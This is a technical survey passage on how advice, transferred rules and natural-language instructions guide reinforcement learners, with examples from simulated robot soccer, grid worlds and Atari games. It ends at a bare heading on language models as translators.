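Here x is the list of numbers that describes the state. The matrix B and the vector d define the condition, a set of linear inequalities that must all hold, and h and β define the limit. An upper limit works the same way, so a teacher can also advise that an action is poor.

The group tested the method on KeepAway, a part of simulated robot soccer in which three "keepers" try to hold the ball for as long as possible against two "takers". The keeper with the ball either holds it or passes to a team-mate. Reward counts the time the team keeps the ball, so Q-values are in seconds. The first rule they gave was:

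IF distanceNearestTaker ≥ 8 THEN Q(hold) ≥ averageQ + distanceNearestTaker − 8

Distances are in metres, and the program calculates averageQ from the current training data. If the average for holding is 10 seconds and the nearest taker is 11 metres away, the advised Q-value is at least 13 seconds. Because the average changes as the keepers improve, the teacher doesn't need to know a good Q-value in advance.

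A rule of this kind covers infinitely many states, and the learner can't check them one by one. The Q-function is linear, Q(x) = wᵀx + b, so linear programming provides a short cut. The rule holds in every state that meets the condition if there is a vector u, with no negative entries, such that

Bᵀu + w − h = 0 and b − β − dᵀu ≥ 0

These conditions are sufficient. For any x with Bx ≤ d, the equation on the left gives (w − h)ᵀx = −uᵀBx, which is at least −uᵀd. The inequality on the right then makes Q(x) − hᵀx − β at least zero, so Q satisfies the rule at x. If distance to the nearest taker is the only feature, the two conditions mean that the value of holding must be at least average at 8 metres and must rise by at least one second for every further metre.

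The learner doesn't have to meet these conditions exactly. It chooses w and b to minimise

‖w‖₁ + |b| + C‖s‖₁ + μ₁‖z‖₁ + μ₂ζ

The first two terms keep the function simple. The entries of s are the errors on the agent's own experience, and z and ζ measure how far the function misses the two advice conditions, roughly in slope and in height. C, μ₁ and μ₂ set how heavily these errors and misses are penalized. If the data conflict strongly enough with the advice, the solution with the lowest total penalty violates the advice and fits the data.

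The group set μ₁ at 10, μ₂ at 100, and C at 100 divided by the number of examples. This choice of C penalizes the learner's average error, so the weight of the data against the advice depends on the size of the disagreement and the proportion of examples that show it, not on the amount of data alone. In the neural network, by contrast, each bad outcome weakens the rule a little further. A designer who wanted experience to override the advice in the long run could lower the penalty for violating advice as training went on, though the group kept it constant.

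The original technique also had a flaw that matters for any rule meant to apply broadly. Suppose the advice is only that Q should be at least 100 when a taker is within 10 metres. Taken literally, this must hold for all values of the other features. But if the function gives any weight to a team-mate's distance, for example, some extreme distance would push Q below 100. The learner would then have to either obey the rule by ignoring every other feature or discard it. The group fixed this by adding to the condition the smallest and largest possible values of each unmentioned feature, which a person giving advice takes for granted.

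In the experiment, 13 distances and angles described the players' positions. For each one, the learner also received 32 yes-or-no features showing which range the number fell into. Without these features, its games lasted about 5 seconds, little better than random play. The learner refitted its functions after every 100 games, using at most 1,500 examples. A second rule covered passing. If a taker was closing in, a team-mate stood further away than the takers, and the gap for the pass was at least 45 degrees wide, then the value of passing to that team-mate should exceed the average by a tenth of a second per degree, up to 6 seconds.

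Over ten runs, keepers with these two rules held the ball longer on average than keepers with the same learning method and no advice. After 2,500 games, their lead was still sizeable and statistically significant (p < 0.01). The group also tried a simpler kind of advice, which adds a fixed bonus to an action's value whenever a rule recommends it, but this brought no improvement when added to the learner that had no advice. The main comparison is fairer than many because the two learners differed only in the advice. But both learned and played under the same conditions, with three keepers against two takers who followed a fixed strategy, so the test did not involve an unseen environment beyond new positions on the field.

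Even with averageQ to help, a teacher has to say how many seconds better an action should be, and few people think about soccer in this way. A variant, also from 2005, asks only for a preference between two actions:

Bx ≤ d ⇒ Qₚ(x) − Qₙ(x) ≥ β

Qₚ is the value of the preferred action and Qₙ is the value of the other. A coach can now advise "when a taker is within 4 metres, passing is better than holding" and set β to zero or a small margin. This advice is equally true for beginners, whose values may be 5 and 6 seconds, and experts, whose values may be 14 and 15. Because the rule links the two actions, the learner must fit their functions together, whereas limits on a single action allow it to fit each function separately. The rule also can't reveal when both values are too high by the same amount, but the agent will still choose the right action. Torrey, Walker and colleagues later used the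 group's regression method in *Using Advice to Transfer Knowledge Acquired in One Reinforcement Learning Task* to pass on advice that came from a learner's experience of a related task.

### Guarantees against bad advice

Unlike the network and the regression method, two other approaches come with proofs that, under certain conditions, bad advice will do no lasting harm. This is because they let advice affect how the agent learns without changing which policy is best.

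One of them works through reward. A designer can pay an agent for following advice, but careless payments can change the task. If a simulated bicycle earns a bonus for each metre it rides towards its goal and loses nothing for riding away, it can collect bonuses for ever by going round in circles. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

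F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that moves to a state of higher potential gains a bonus and loses it if it goes back. In the discounted sum of an episode's bonuses, all the potentials cancel except those of the first and last states. If the potential at the end is always zero, every route from the same starting point receives the same total bonus, so the best policy with the bonuses is also the best policy without them.

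Advice is usually about actions, and in 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to cover them. The potential now belongs to a state and an action together:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

To advise the agent to go left in a certain state, the designer sets Φ to 1 for that state and action and to 0 everywhere else. Under the formula, an agent that follows the advice receives an extra reward of −1. If it chose the action with the highest learned value, the advice would therefore discourage the recommended move. To correct for this, the agent must add the potential back and choose actions by P(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

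Substituting P into the learning rule shows what this achieves. The rule with the extra reward is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + F + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a′ is the action the agent rates highest in s′. Writing everything in terms of P makes the potentials cancel, and what remains is

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [ r + γP(s′, a′) − P(s, a) ]

This is ordinary Q-learning, except that P starts from Φ, whereas an agent without advice would start from zero. The advice is a first guess about values. If going left is worth nothing and α is 0.5, the guess falls from 1 to 0.5 after one attempt and to 0.25 after two.

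When advice is encoded as a potential, which assigns a number to each state, a Q-learning agent ends up with the same best policy whatever the advice was, if the usual conditions for convergence hold. These include keeping a separate value for each state and action and continuing to try all of them. The guarantee doesn't cover how long this takes, and bad advice can make it much longer. The advice also doesn't help the agent in states where the potential is zero. Someone has to turn a general rule into a number for every state it covers, and work out the numbers again if the environment changes.

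Advice in temporal logic can stay general, and it can refer to the order of events. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formal language with operators for "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "next" (○). In their grid worlds, "get the key and then go to the door, and never step on a nail" becomes

◇(at(key) ∧ ○◇at(door)) ∧ □¬at(nail)

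with the last part repeated for each nail. A program turns the formula into small state machines that keep track of how much of the advice the agent has carried out. Once the agent has the key, for example, the relevant machine points to the door. Strictly speaking, a single step on a nail breaks the advice for the rest of the episode, but the program then restores the machine's previous state so that the agent goes on avoiding the other nails.

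The learner is a version of R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment. R-MAX treats every untried action as if it would bring the highest possible reward, so the agent heads for the nearest one. With advice, the agent instead heads for untried actions that seem to bring it closer to satisfying the next part of the advice formula, and leaves those that seem to break the advice until last. The agent needs some prior knowledge to judge what is closer, so Toro Icarte and colleagues gave it the number of squares to each object, ignoring walls. For example, a key three squares to the right appears to be two squares away after a move to the right.

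Advice affects only the order in which the agent explores. The agent eventually tries every action it can reach, whatever the formula recommends. In a deterministic world, where an action always has the same result in the same state, one attempt teaches the agent that result. The agent therefore ends up with a complete model of everything it can reach and can calculate the best policy without consulting the advice, which proves that it converges to an optimal policy. *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, stated that the agent would also reach a near-optimal policy in worlds with random outcomes. The later paper describes this only as an expected result and leaves it for further investigation.

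The proof has a drawback outside a simulator, because the agent must eventually fall into every hole it can reach to be certain that advice against holes is right. This is acceptable when an episode can restart, but a person who warns a robot about a staircase wouldn't want it to fall down the stairs to test the warning.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested advice in a grid of 25 by 50 squares, where agents lost 1 point for every action and 10 for stepping on a nail, and earned 1,000 for reaching the door with the key. Agents deliberately given the bad advice to visit every nail did poorly at first, then slowly recovered and converged to the best policy. Agents told to get the key and go to the door soon found a policy that did so, but they walked over nails and took longer to find the best policy than agents with no advice. The agents without advice explored nearby squares first, which delayed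 reaching the door but helped them map the grid faster.

The researchers also tested advice on ten harder, randomly generated maps, each a row of four rooms with a locked door between one room and the next. Each square had a one in nine chance of being a nail, and the same was true for walls and for holes. An agent that fell into a hole lost 1,000 points, and the episode ended. Standard R-MAX, which had no advice, never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps. Agents advised only to collect keys and go to doors also failed, because they always fell into a hole first. Advice to avoid nails and holes worked better, and combining the two kinds of advice worked best.

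Part of this gain may have come from the information that the agents needed to follow the advice. An agent with advice could use the position of every key, nail and hole, while standard R-MAX had none of these positions and had to discover each hole by falling into it. A fairer comparison would give the positions to both. The same formulas worked on all ten maps because they refer to nails and holes rather than to particular squares. However, each agent learned its map from scratch, so only the advice carried over to the new layouts, not a learned policy.

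## Rules learned in one task and given as advice in another

People wrote all the advice in the systems above. Between 2005 and 2009, Lisa Torrey, Jude Shavlik and Trevor Walker at the University of Wisconsin, with Richard Maclin at the University of Minnesota, generated most of their advice with a program. The program analyzed an agent's experience of one game, the source task, and produced advice for an agent learning another, the target task. This advice contained no English, so the experiments help separate the effect of general statements from the effect of language.

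All the games come from simulated robot soccer. In KeepAway, described above, the learners earn a point for every time step they keep the ball. In MoveDownfield, they try to get the ball across a line by passing or running with it, and they gain reward for moving forward and lose it for moving back. In BreakAway, they have ten seconds to score, and they can also shoot at the left, right or centre of the goal. They earn 1 point for a goal and nothing otherwise. A "3-on-2" game has three learners against two opponents, one of whom is a goalie in BreakAway.

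BreakAway is hard to learn from scratch. *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning* (Torrey, Walker and colleagues, 2008) reports that players acting at random score in about 1% of 3-on-2 games, and that a standard reinforcement learner needs about 2,000 games to reach 50%. Experience in KeepAway should help, since BreakAway attackers also have to keep the ball. But Q-values in KeepAway can be much larger than those in BreakAway, which lie between 0 and 1, so copying the KeepAway values would mislead the new agent.

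### From recorded games to a rule

The group's first solution, in 2005, was to pass on experience as preferences between actions, which do not specify the size of the Q-values. Torrey and colleagues took the formula for each KeepAway Q-value, replaced its features with BreakAway features, and advised the new agent to prefer any action whose resulting value was clearly higher. Across ten runs of 2-on-1 BreakAway, this advice slightly hurt performance at first, began to help after about 2,500 games, and modestly improved the final result.

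A Q-value formula mixes general knowledge with details of the game it came from, so the group switched to extracting separate rules, each describing when one action works. *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking* (Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, 2009) describes the procedure.

1. The program records games from the source task, including each state, action and outcome.
2. It sorts the recorded states into examples. A pass is a positive example if it reached the intended player and its Q-value was at least 1.05 times that of every other action. Negative examples are failed passes and states where the agent did something else that was clearly better. The program discards unclear cases, such as states where several actions looked equally good.
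3. It searches for a rule that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, using inductive logic programming. The search starts from one positive example, lists everything true of it, and builds a rule from those conditions one at a time. It can replace a particular player with a variable such as "Teammate", so that one rule covers passes to anybody.
4. It translates the rule into the terms of the target task, using a mapping written by a person.
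5. It gives the result to the new agent as a preference, through the regression method described above, so the agent can still violate the advice at a price.

The search in the third step scores each rule by 2PR/(P + R), where P is the fraction of the rule's selections that are positive examples and R is the fraction of all positive examples that the rule selects. For example, a rule that selects half of the good passes and is right in 80% of its selections scores 0.62.

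*Skill Acquisition Via Transfer Learning and Advice Taking*, by Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, gives a rule learned from a version of KeepAway in which the player with the ball, k0, could also move. The table shows this rule and its translation to 3-on-2 BreakAway for one of the two teammates of a0, the player with the ball. In BreakAway, d0 is the only defender besides the goalie.

| | Rule learned in KeepAway | Advice for BreakAway |
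|---|---|---|
| If | distance(k0, Teammate) > 14 | distance(a0, a1) > 14 |
| and | angle(Teammate, k0, ClosestTaker) is 30–150° | angle(a1, a0, ClosestDefender) is 30–150° |
| and | distance(k0, Taker) < 7 | distance(a0, d0) < 7 |
| and | distance(k0, Player) < 11 | distance(a0, Player) < 11 |
| then | pass to Teammate | prefer passing to a1 |

This means the agent should pass when an opponent is close, the teammate is some way off and nobody blocks the ball. A second copy of the advice covers the other teammate, a2.

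The new agent's learning method can't handle a condition such as "some attacker is 10 to 20 away and has a clear angle". When a rule contains one, the program adds a feature to the target task that indicates whether the condition holds. An agent with transferred rules may therefore have useful features that the comparison agent lacks, and these could account for part of its advantage.

### The human-written mapping

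The mapping for rules is a short list of matching objects. The keeper with the ball corresponds to the attacker with the ball, and each taker corresponds to the defender. The search uses only features that exist in both games, so nobody has to translate the rest. For example, a rule from MoveDownfield can use the distance to the finishing line if the target is a larger game of MoveDownfield, but not if it is BreakAway.

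Transferring values or a whole policy takes more work, because the person has to find a match for every feature in the formulas. KeepAway agents measure each player's distance from the centre of the field, which has no counterpart in BreakAway. The group replaced these distances with fixed numbers they considered typical, 15 for keepers and 10 for takers.

A mapping can also contain an insight about the two games. In *Knowledge Transfer Via Advice Taking*, Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2005) suggest treating a shot as a pass to an imaginary teammate in the goal. Knowledge about passing then becomes advice about shooting, which KeepAway players never do. A person had to supply this analogy to the program.

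### The same experience as values, a policy or rules

The most useful comparison is in *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, where Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006) transferred experience from the same source tasks in three forms. Some agents started with the translated Q-values and played by them for 250 games before learning further. Others received the old policy as a large set of preferences, and a third group received a few rules. For each transfer, the researchers trained five agents on the source task, used each for five runs on the target task, and compared these 25 runs with 25 runs of standard reinforcement learning.

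The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the difference in area under the learning curve over 3,000 games. An interval entirely above zero means that transfer helped, and one entirely below zero means that it hurt. In BreakAway, a difference of 200 is roughly 200 extra goals, or about 7 more per 100 games.

| Source → target | Values | Policy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakAway 2-on-1 → 3-on-2 | −12 to 101 | 39 to 161 | 64 to 203 |
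| MoveDownfield 3-on-2 → 4-on-3 | −871 to 1,227 | 118 to 2,522 | 3,683 to 6,437 |
| KeepAway 3-on-2 → 4-on-3 | −199 to 214 | 93 to 510 | −114 to 389 |
| MoveDownfield → BreakAway, both 3-on-2 | −170 to −50 | −54 to 71 | 154 to 278, with human advice |
| KeepAway → BreakAway, both 3-on-2 | −161 to −40 | 0 to 121 | 176 to 300, with human advice |

Copied values hurt performance whenever the game changed, and the agents needed about half of the training to recover. When only the team size changed, copied values gave an early lead that soon disappeared. The learning method may partly explain this, because it refits its Q-functions from scratch after every 25 games. The researchers expected an agent making small updates to have avoided the sudden drop.

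Policy advice was safer than copied values and usually helped a little. In *Relational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Torrey (2009) judged the gains too small to matter in practice.

Rules produced the largest gains in the table, but the comparison with policy advice is not entirely fair, because in the two transfers to a different game, only the agents with rules also received advice from a person. When Torrey later tested rules directly against policy advice, rules did significantly better in both transfers to a different game. In the three transfers without human advice, rules did significantly better only in MoveDownfield, and the differences in BreakAway and KeepAway could have been due to chance.

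A further test removed the human advice from the transfer between MoveDownfield and BreakAway. The rules still improved learning significantly over standard reinforcement learning, though by less than before. Policy advice had made no significant difference in the same transfer. This is the best evidence in the series that rules can carry over to a different game where a full policy does not. However, it comes from a single pair of games, and the researchers reported no direct comparison of the two methods.

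### What the person's advice added

For the transfer from KeepAway to BreakAway, the person gave three kinds of advice:

- Shoot at a part of the goal that is less than 10 away if the angle between it and the goalie is more than 40 degrees.
- Move ahead when the goal is more than 10 away.
- Pass only to a teammate who is nearer the goal.

Agents couldn't have learned any of this from KeepAway, which has no goal to shoot at. In the experiment with the passing rule shown above, Torrey and colleagues tested the rule and the human advice separately and together, with ten runs of each. Agents given only the rule scored more often than those without advice for the first 2,500 games, but the difference was significant only at the 90% confidence level. Agents given both were ahead at the 95% level at nearly every point over 5,000 games. The combination was significantly better than either part alone,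 and its gain was larger than the two separate gains added together. This may be because the passing rule helps a player keep the ball long enough to use the advice about shooting.

Human advice could help a lot without any transfer. In the 2008 experiments, agents given only the shooting advice stayed ahead of standard learners for about 1,750 games. Agents also given rules from MoveDownfield stayed ahead for about as long. The length of a lead doesn't show its size, but these results make it hard to credit the rules with most of the benefit. With rules from KeepAway and all three kinds of human advice, the lead lasted about 2,750 games.

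The exact numbers in the human advice were not critical. The researchers tried one version that encouraged shooting from up to 15 away and another that allowed it only within 5, and both worked well. The learned rules sometimes included conditions that a person probably wouldn't choose. For example, a shooting rule learned from 2-on-1 BreakAway required a wide opening and a *minimum* distance of 6 from the goal. The researchers explained that the rule did not need a maximum distance because wide openings only occur fairly close to the goal.

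### When the advice fits badly

The researchers tested the effect of bad advice by reversing the inequalities in the human advice, so that players were told to pass backwards, shoot from far away at narrow angles, and keep moving when they were close to the goal. Agents that received only this advice did worse at first and then recovered completely. In a later experiment with 25 runs, the researchers combined the bad advice with rules from KeepAway. These agents learned about as well as those without transfer, so the bad advice had cancelled the benefit of the rules.

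The agents could have recovered partly because they gathered evidence against the advice and partly because the penalty for violating any advice, good or bad, shrank during training. In the 2006 comparison, the penalty halved every 1,000 games, so only an eighth of it remained after 3,000. The recovery therefore doesn't prove that the agents learned the advice was bad. A test with a constant penalty would have separated the two explanations.

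Treating rules as revisable advice also limits how quickly they can help. Torrey compared this approach with one in which the new agent follows a strategy from the source task for its first 100 games. The program extracted the strategy as a sequence of actions, with rules for when to move from one to the next. A typical strategy from 2-on-1 BreakAway was to pass, move, shoot right and then shoot left. The first shot seems to have been a feint that drew the goalie to one side, while a teammate collected the ball and took the real shot.

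In larger games of BreakAway, agents that copied such a strategy scored well immediately, whereas agents given rules as advice improved gradually. In the 3-on-2 game, the lead from copying lasted about 1,000 games and the lead from rules about 1,500. The two methods did not differ significantly over all of training. Torrey recommended copying for closely related tasks and advice for more distant ones, but did not test copied strategies on a different game.

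### Abstraction without language

The passing rule carries over because it applies to any teammate and doesn't specify how many seconds of possession a pass is worth. The policy advice also left out the size of the reward, but it kept the weights of many particular features and was less effective in some of the transfers.

Later work suggests that values can also be useful if the program expresses them in general terms. Torrey and Shavlik's *Policy Transfer via Markov Logic Networks* transferred both Q-functions and policies as sets of weighted logical rules, which the new agent followed for an initial period. In the 2008 experiments, Q-values in this form worked about as well as a copied strategy when the team size in BreakAway increased. The researchers changed both the form of the knowledge and how the agent used it, so the result can't show how much the general form contributed.

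A general statement can therefore help in a new task even if nobody has worded it. The agents in these experiments always trained in the target task, so the results concern faster learning there, not success on the first attempt. In the soccer experiments, people still had to explain how the two games corresponded and what to do about a goal, which the KeepAway agent had never seen. Agents built on language models can now write similar lessons for themselves in English.

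## Turning English sentences into guidance for a learner

None of the learners described so far could have used the sentence "hold the ball when nobody is near". Before the sentence can affect a KeepAway player, a person or a program has to match "hold" to an action, work out that "nobody" refers to opponents and not team-mates, and turn "near" into a distance in metres. In the systems above, people did this grounding when they wrote formal rules.

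*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) illustrates the difficulties with examples from a video game. To follow "Jump over the snake", an agent has to find the snake in an image and match "jump" to one of its numbered actions. The sentence also leaves out a step, because the agent may have to walk up to the snake first. Another teacher might say "hop", or skip the details and say "collect the key".

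### Rewriting a sentence as a rule

In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues divided the problem between a program that would translate English into formal rules and a reinforcement learner that would take the rules as advice. The rules were in CLang, short for Coach Language, which comes from a RoboCup competition where teams try to give the most useful instructions to a simulated soccer side. A CLang rule has a condition and a directive, which tells certain players to do something or not to do it.

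The simplest of their translators looks for known phrases and replaces each with a piece of CLang, labelled with its grammatical role. This is how it handles "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10":

| Phrase pattern | CLang piece | What the sentence becomes |
|---|---|---|
| player N has the ball | CONDITION: (bowner our {N}) | If CONDITION, player 2 should pass to player 10 |
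| pass to player N | ACTION: (pass {N}) | If CONDITION, player 2 should ACTION |
| player N should ACTION | DIRECTIVE: (do our {N} ACTION) | If CONDITION, DIRECTIVE |
| If CONDITION, DIRECTIVE | RULE: (CONDITION DIRECTIVE) | RULE |

The finished rule is ((bowner our {2}) (do our {2} (pass {10}))), where "bowner" means the owner of the ball. The last pattern works for any condition and any directive, so the program doesn't need a pattern for every sentence, but it still needs one for each phrasing, such as "player 2 is in possession". A program called SILT therefore learned the patterns from annotated examples.

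For these examples, the researchers wrote English versions of 500 CLang statements that teams had prepared for the 2003 competition. They trained the translator on 90% of the sentences and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with a different 10% held out each time. It translated about a third of the new sentences completely correctly, and most of the others mostly correctly. Even a mostly correct translation can do harm. For example, one sentence tells players not to pass to the goalie, and a translation that missed only the "not" would tell them to pass to the goalie. The test was easier than real coaching because every English sentence was written from a CLang statement and so had an exact CLang equivalent.

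### Adding two points to an action

The learner in the study played three-on-two KeepAway on a field 20 metres square. Kuhlmann and colleagues added an "advice unit", which checks the rules whenever the keeper with the ball chooses an action. If a rule's condition holds, the unit adds 2.0 to the value of an action the rule recommends, or subtracts 2.0 from the value of an action it advises against. The keeper then usually takes the action with the highest total.

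Suppose the learned values are 7.0 for holding and 8.5 for the better of the two passes. Without advice, the keeper passes. If a rule recommends holding, the unit adds 2.0, which raises the total for holding to 9.0, and the keeper holds. Now suppose that holding is actually worth only 6.0. The total is 3.0 too high, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first correction lowers the learned value from 7.0 to 6.7. The second lowers it to 6.43. The unit still adds 2.0, but the total is now 8.43, so the keeper goes back to passing. If holding had been worth 9.0, the total would have been correct and the learned value would have stayed at 7.0.

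For a learner that stores a separate value for every state and action, this is the same as raising its initial estimate by 2.0, as in the potential-based method of Wiewiora and colleagues. The KeepAway learner instead shared its estimates between similar states. The advice unit could also use information that the learner's 13 distances and angles did not directly include, such as which quarter of the field a team-mate was in. A coach can therefore mention things the learner doesn't measure, but bad advice may be harder to cancel because the learner's measurements don't always identify exactly where the rule applies.

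Kuhlmann and colleagues tested four pieces of advice, which they described as first thoughts after watching the keepers train. They ran five training trials with each and five with no advice.

| Advice | Rule | Effect on how long keepers kept the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres | Consistently longer |
| Quadrant | Pass to a team-mate in another quarter of the field if no opponent is there | Longer |
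| Lane | Pass to a team-mate if no opponent is in the triangle between you | Longer, but by less |
| Edge | Don't pass if you and the team-mate are both in the same 5-metre strip along the edge | No consistent benefit, though one trial seemed to improve |

Hold and Quadrant advice improved play but, to the researchers' surprise, did not speed up learning. Keepers given two or more pieces of advice at once typically did better than keepers without advice, but worse than keepers with a single piece. The researchers suggested that conflicting rules cancel out. In the example above, if Hold advice raises holding to 9.0 and Lane advice raises the pass to 10.5, the keeper passes, as it would have without advice. The Wisconsin group's soccer players, by contrast, gained more from a learned rule and human advice together than from the two separately, perhaps because those pieces of advice applied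 at different moments.

In all these trials, the researchers wrote the rules directly in CLang instead of translating them from English. The study therefore tested translation and learning from rules separately, and it doesn't show how the translator's mistakes would have affected the keepers. The translator's training sentences were also about full soccer, with goalies and shots, which KeepAway doesn't have.

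### Sorting advice from warnings

CLang conditions contain numbers, such as 8 metres, and people rarely talk in numbers. For *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (2017), Krening, Harrison and colleagues asked five people to explain how to play a Mario Bros. game. None of them gave a distance, position or speed. They talked about objects, as in "jump on enemies".

The researchers' system therefore attaches an action to a type of object and leaves the agent to find out where the advice works. It first uses sentiment analysis, a technique for judging whether a text is positive or negative, to classify each sentence as recommending an action or warning against it. The sentiment analysis software was trained on film reviews. The system treats positive and neutral sentences as advice and negative ones as warnings.

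This caused errors in a game full of enemies and deadly drops. For example, the software classified "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative, although it recommends jumping. The researchers corrected many such errors by splitting negative sentences into clauses and treating a sentence as advice if at least half its clauses were positive or neutral. Accuracy rose from 56% to 83% for free-form explanations, and from 50% to 86% for explanations in which the researchers had asked for one recommended action per object. However, only 4 of the 44 sentences in the second group were warnings, so a program that labelled every sentence as advice would have been right 91% of the time.

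Once the system has an object, an action and a label, it sets a temporary value of +2,000 for advice or −2,000 for a warning, far larger than any reward in the game. It adds up the values for all the objects in view. In the researchers' example, Mario is near a coin and an enemy. The teacher has advised walking right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and has warned against walking left near coins and walking right into enemies.

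| Action | Coin | Enemy | Total at first | Total after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 | +2,000 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Walk right | +2,000 | −2,000 | 0 | −40 |
| Walk left | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −1 |

While the agent follows the advice, it also learns ordinary Q-values. After it has tried the advice in a given state a set number of times, such as 25, the system removes the temporary value there and the agent relies on what it has learned. In the table, the agent has learned that walking right into an enemy is much worse than missing a coin, which the original advice didn't say. It also learned where the advice applied. Jumping right at a Goomba, a walking enemy, worked at a middle distance but hurt Mario when the Goomba was directly overhead.

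With the best participant's advice, Mario fell into chasms about 16% of the time after 400 rounds of training, compared with 34% with no advice. An agent given deliberately harmful advice, which one of the researchers wrote, also ended at 34%. Mediocre advice could be harder to overcome than harmful advice. When a coin was above Mario and to the right, following mediocre advice earned some reward, so the agent had less incentive to find something better.

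The agents, however, learned from a survey rather than from the participants' spoken sentences. Participants chose an action for each object from a list, so their advice was already grounded in the game's objects and actions. The way the researchers asked for advice also mattered. Nobody mentioned chasms, the main cause of death in the game, in a free explanation, but everyone gave advice about them in the survey. When participants had to speak in the form "when Mario encounters an object, he should do this action", they gave more usable sentences, but almost all of them just said to jump. The researchers blamed this on the mental effort of fitting an answer to the form.

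### Four spoken words

Newtonian Action Advice, described earlier, avoids most of the grounding problem by accepting only "up", "down", "left" and "right". In Krening's test game, the agent had to find an injured person and take them to an exit without touching a radiation leak. Each instruction lasted five steps. Using only "down" and "right", a simulated teacher got the agent through in 10 steps, for a reward of 102. With four instructions, the teacher sent it on a safer route of 12 steps, for a reward of 100. The agent kept to the longer route because the method is designed to make it do the task the teacher's way, even when that earns less reward.

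Long-lasting instructions can also hurt performance. When the simulated teacher spoke at random on 20% of steps, agents that followed each instruction for five steps did better at first than agents that followed it for one, but did worse later because they kept walking into walls. Krening argued that a person watching would soon have corrected them, then tested the method with 24 people who weren't experts in machine learning. Each person trained one agent with the four words and another with spoken critique, such as "that's great", which the second agent used through policy shaping.

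People found the agent that took advice less frustrating (p = 0.005) and more intelligent (p < 0.001) than the one that took critique. They also rated it clearer in how it used their input, quicker to respond and better at the task. It earned more reward, took fewer steps and needed less training time, while the number of spoken inputs did not differ significantly between the two. This fits the earlier point that advice is more informative than critique. But the agents also differed in how strictly they obeyed, and only the critique went through a sentiment filter, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from advice itself. The advice was also tied to particular squares, so an agent that had stored "left" for a square near the radiation would have no use for it on a new map.

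### Turning an instruction into reward

The systems described so far use advice to choose actions. Goyal and colleagues instead turned it into extra reward. Their program, LEARN, compares an instruction with the agent's past actions and rewards behaviour that seems to match.

LEARN's neural network was trained on recordings of people playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with ladders, ropes, skulls and keys. The researchers cut 20 recordings into 2,708 three-second clips and paid online workers to describe them as instructions. After removing useless answers such as "Good game!", they had 6,870 descriptions, many with spelling mistakes. The network's inputs are an instruction and a list of how often each of the game's 18 actions occurred, without the screen image. It estimates the probability that the two are related, p_R, or unrelated, p_U.

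The difference between these probabilities, φ = p_R − p_U, is the potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's formula, so each step earns the agent γφ(now) − φ(one step ago). Suppose the instruction is "go left", γ is 0.99, and the network is undecided, so φ is 0. The agent moves left, and φ rises to 0.4, which earns it 0.396. If it then moves right and φ falls back to 0, it loses 0.4. Goyal and colleagues treated the counts of past actions as part of the state and proved that the best policy stays optimal, as it does with other potentials.

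The tests of LEARN covered 15 tasks. In each task, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a certain place and nothing otherwise. After 500,000 steps, agents with language rewards had completed 1,529 episodes on average, compared with 903 for agents without them. That is 69% more, although the paper gives the increase as 60%. Agents with language rewards learned significantly faster in 11 tasks and significantly slower in one.

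In the task where the agents learned more slowly, two of the three descriptions included the word "jump", which LEARN matched poorly to actions. The game has separate actions for jumping, jumping left and jumping right, and people tend to use the same word for all three. "Climb down the ladder" worked better, because LEARN rewarded moving down and discouraged everything else. But LEARN could not have distinguished a ladder from a rope. It also ignored the order of actions, so it treated "jump, then go left" and "go left, then jump" as the same instruction, and it couldn't use "avoid the skulls" at all.

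The researchers trained the network on clips from 14 of the 24 rooms in the game's first level and kept the other 10 for validation and testing. The words therefore stayed useful in new layouts, but this transfer was fairly easy because pressing "down" has the same name in every room. The agent itself learned each task from scratch. The researchers also didn't compare against agents given instructions from the wrong task, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the meaning of the words. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) later extended LEARN, and its agents completed the same 15 tasks more often on average than the original.

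### Changing values or changing rewards

An advice unit affects the agent's next choice, whereas a language reward has no effect until the agent has acted, so the agent must still come across the right action by itself. However, a designer can add a language reward to any reinforcement-learning algorithm, including those that don't calculate Q-values. Goyal and colleagues used an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

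Both methods can go wrong if learning can't correct the bonus. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) had an agent play a simplified version of the Atari game *Kangaroo*, with no enemies, where a mother kangaroo climbs to reach her baby. They gave the agent the advice "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" by raising the Q-value of going up. The agent began to climb down ladders so that it could go up them again, and got stuck in a loop. Without advice, it could learn to play almost perfectly.

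They then tried having the agent ask for advice in the state where it is least certain what to do. The expert can name just an action, or also give the facts that make it right. For example, in *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the agent might ask about a state with two divers nearby and little oxygen left. If the expert just says "go up", the advice applies only to states that match the whole description. If the expert adds that low oxygen is the reason, the advice applies whenever oxygen is low, wherever the divers are.

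After 300,000 training steps, the agent scored 110 in *Seaquest* when experts gave reasons for their advice and 40 when they didn't. In *Kangaroo* the scores were closer, at 55 and 51. The *Seaquest* agent could ask only five questions, so each answer had to cover as many states as possible. The *Seaquest* result supports the argument that advice applies to more states when it includes the condition for following it. However, the experts gave their reasons as logical predicates, so the agent didn't have to extract the condition from English.

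### Language models as translators

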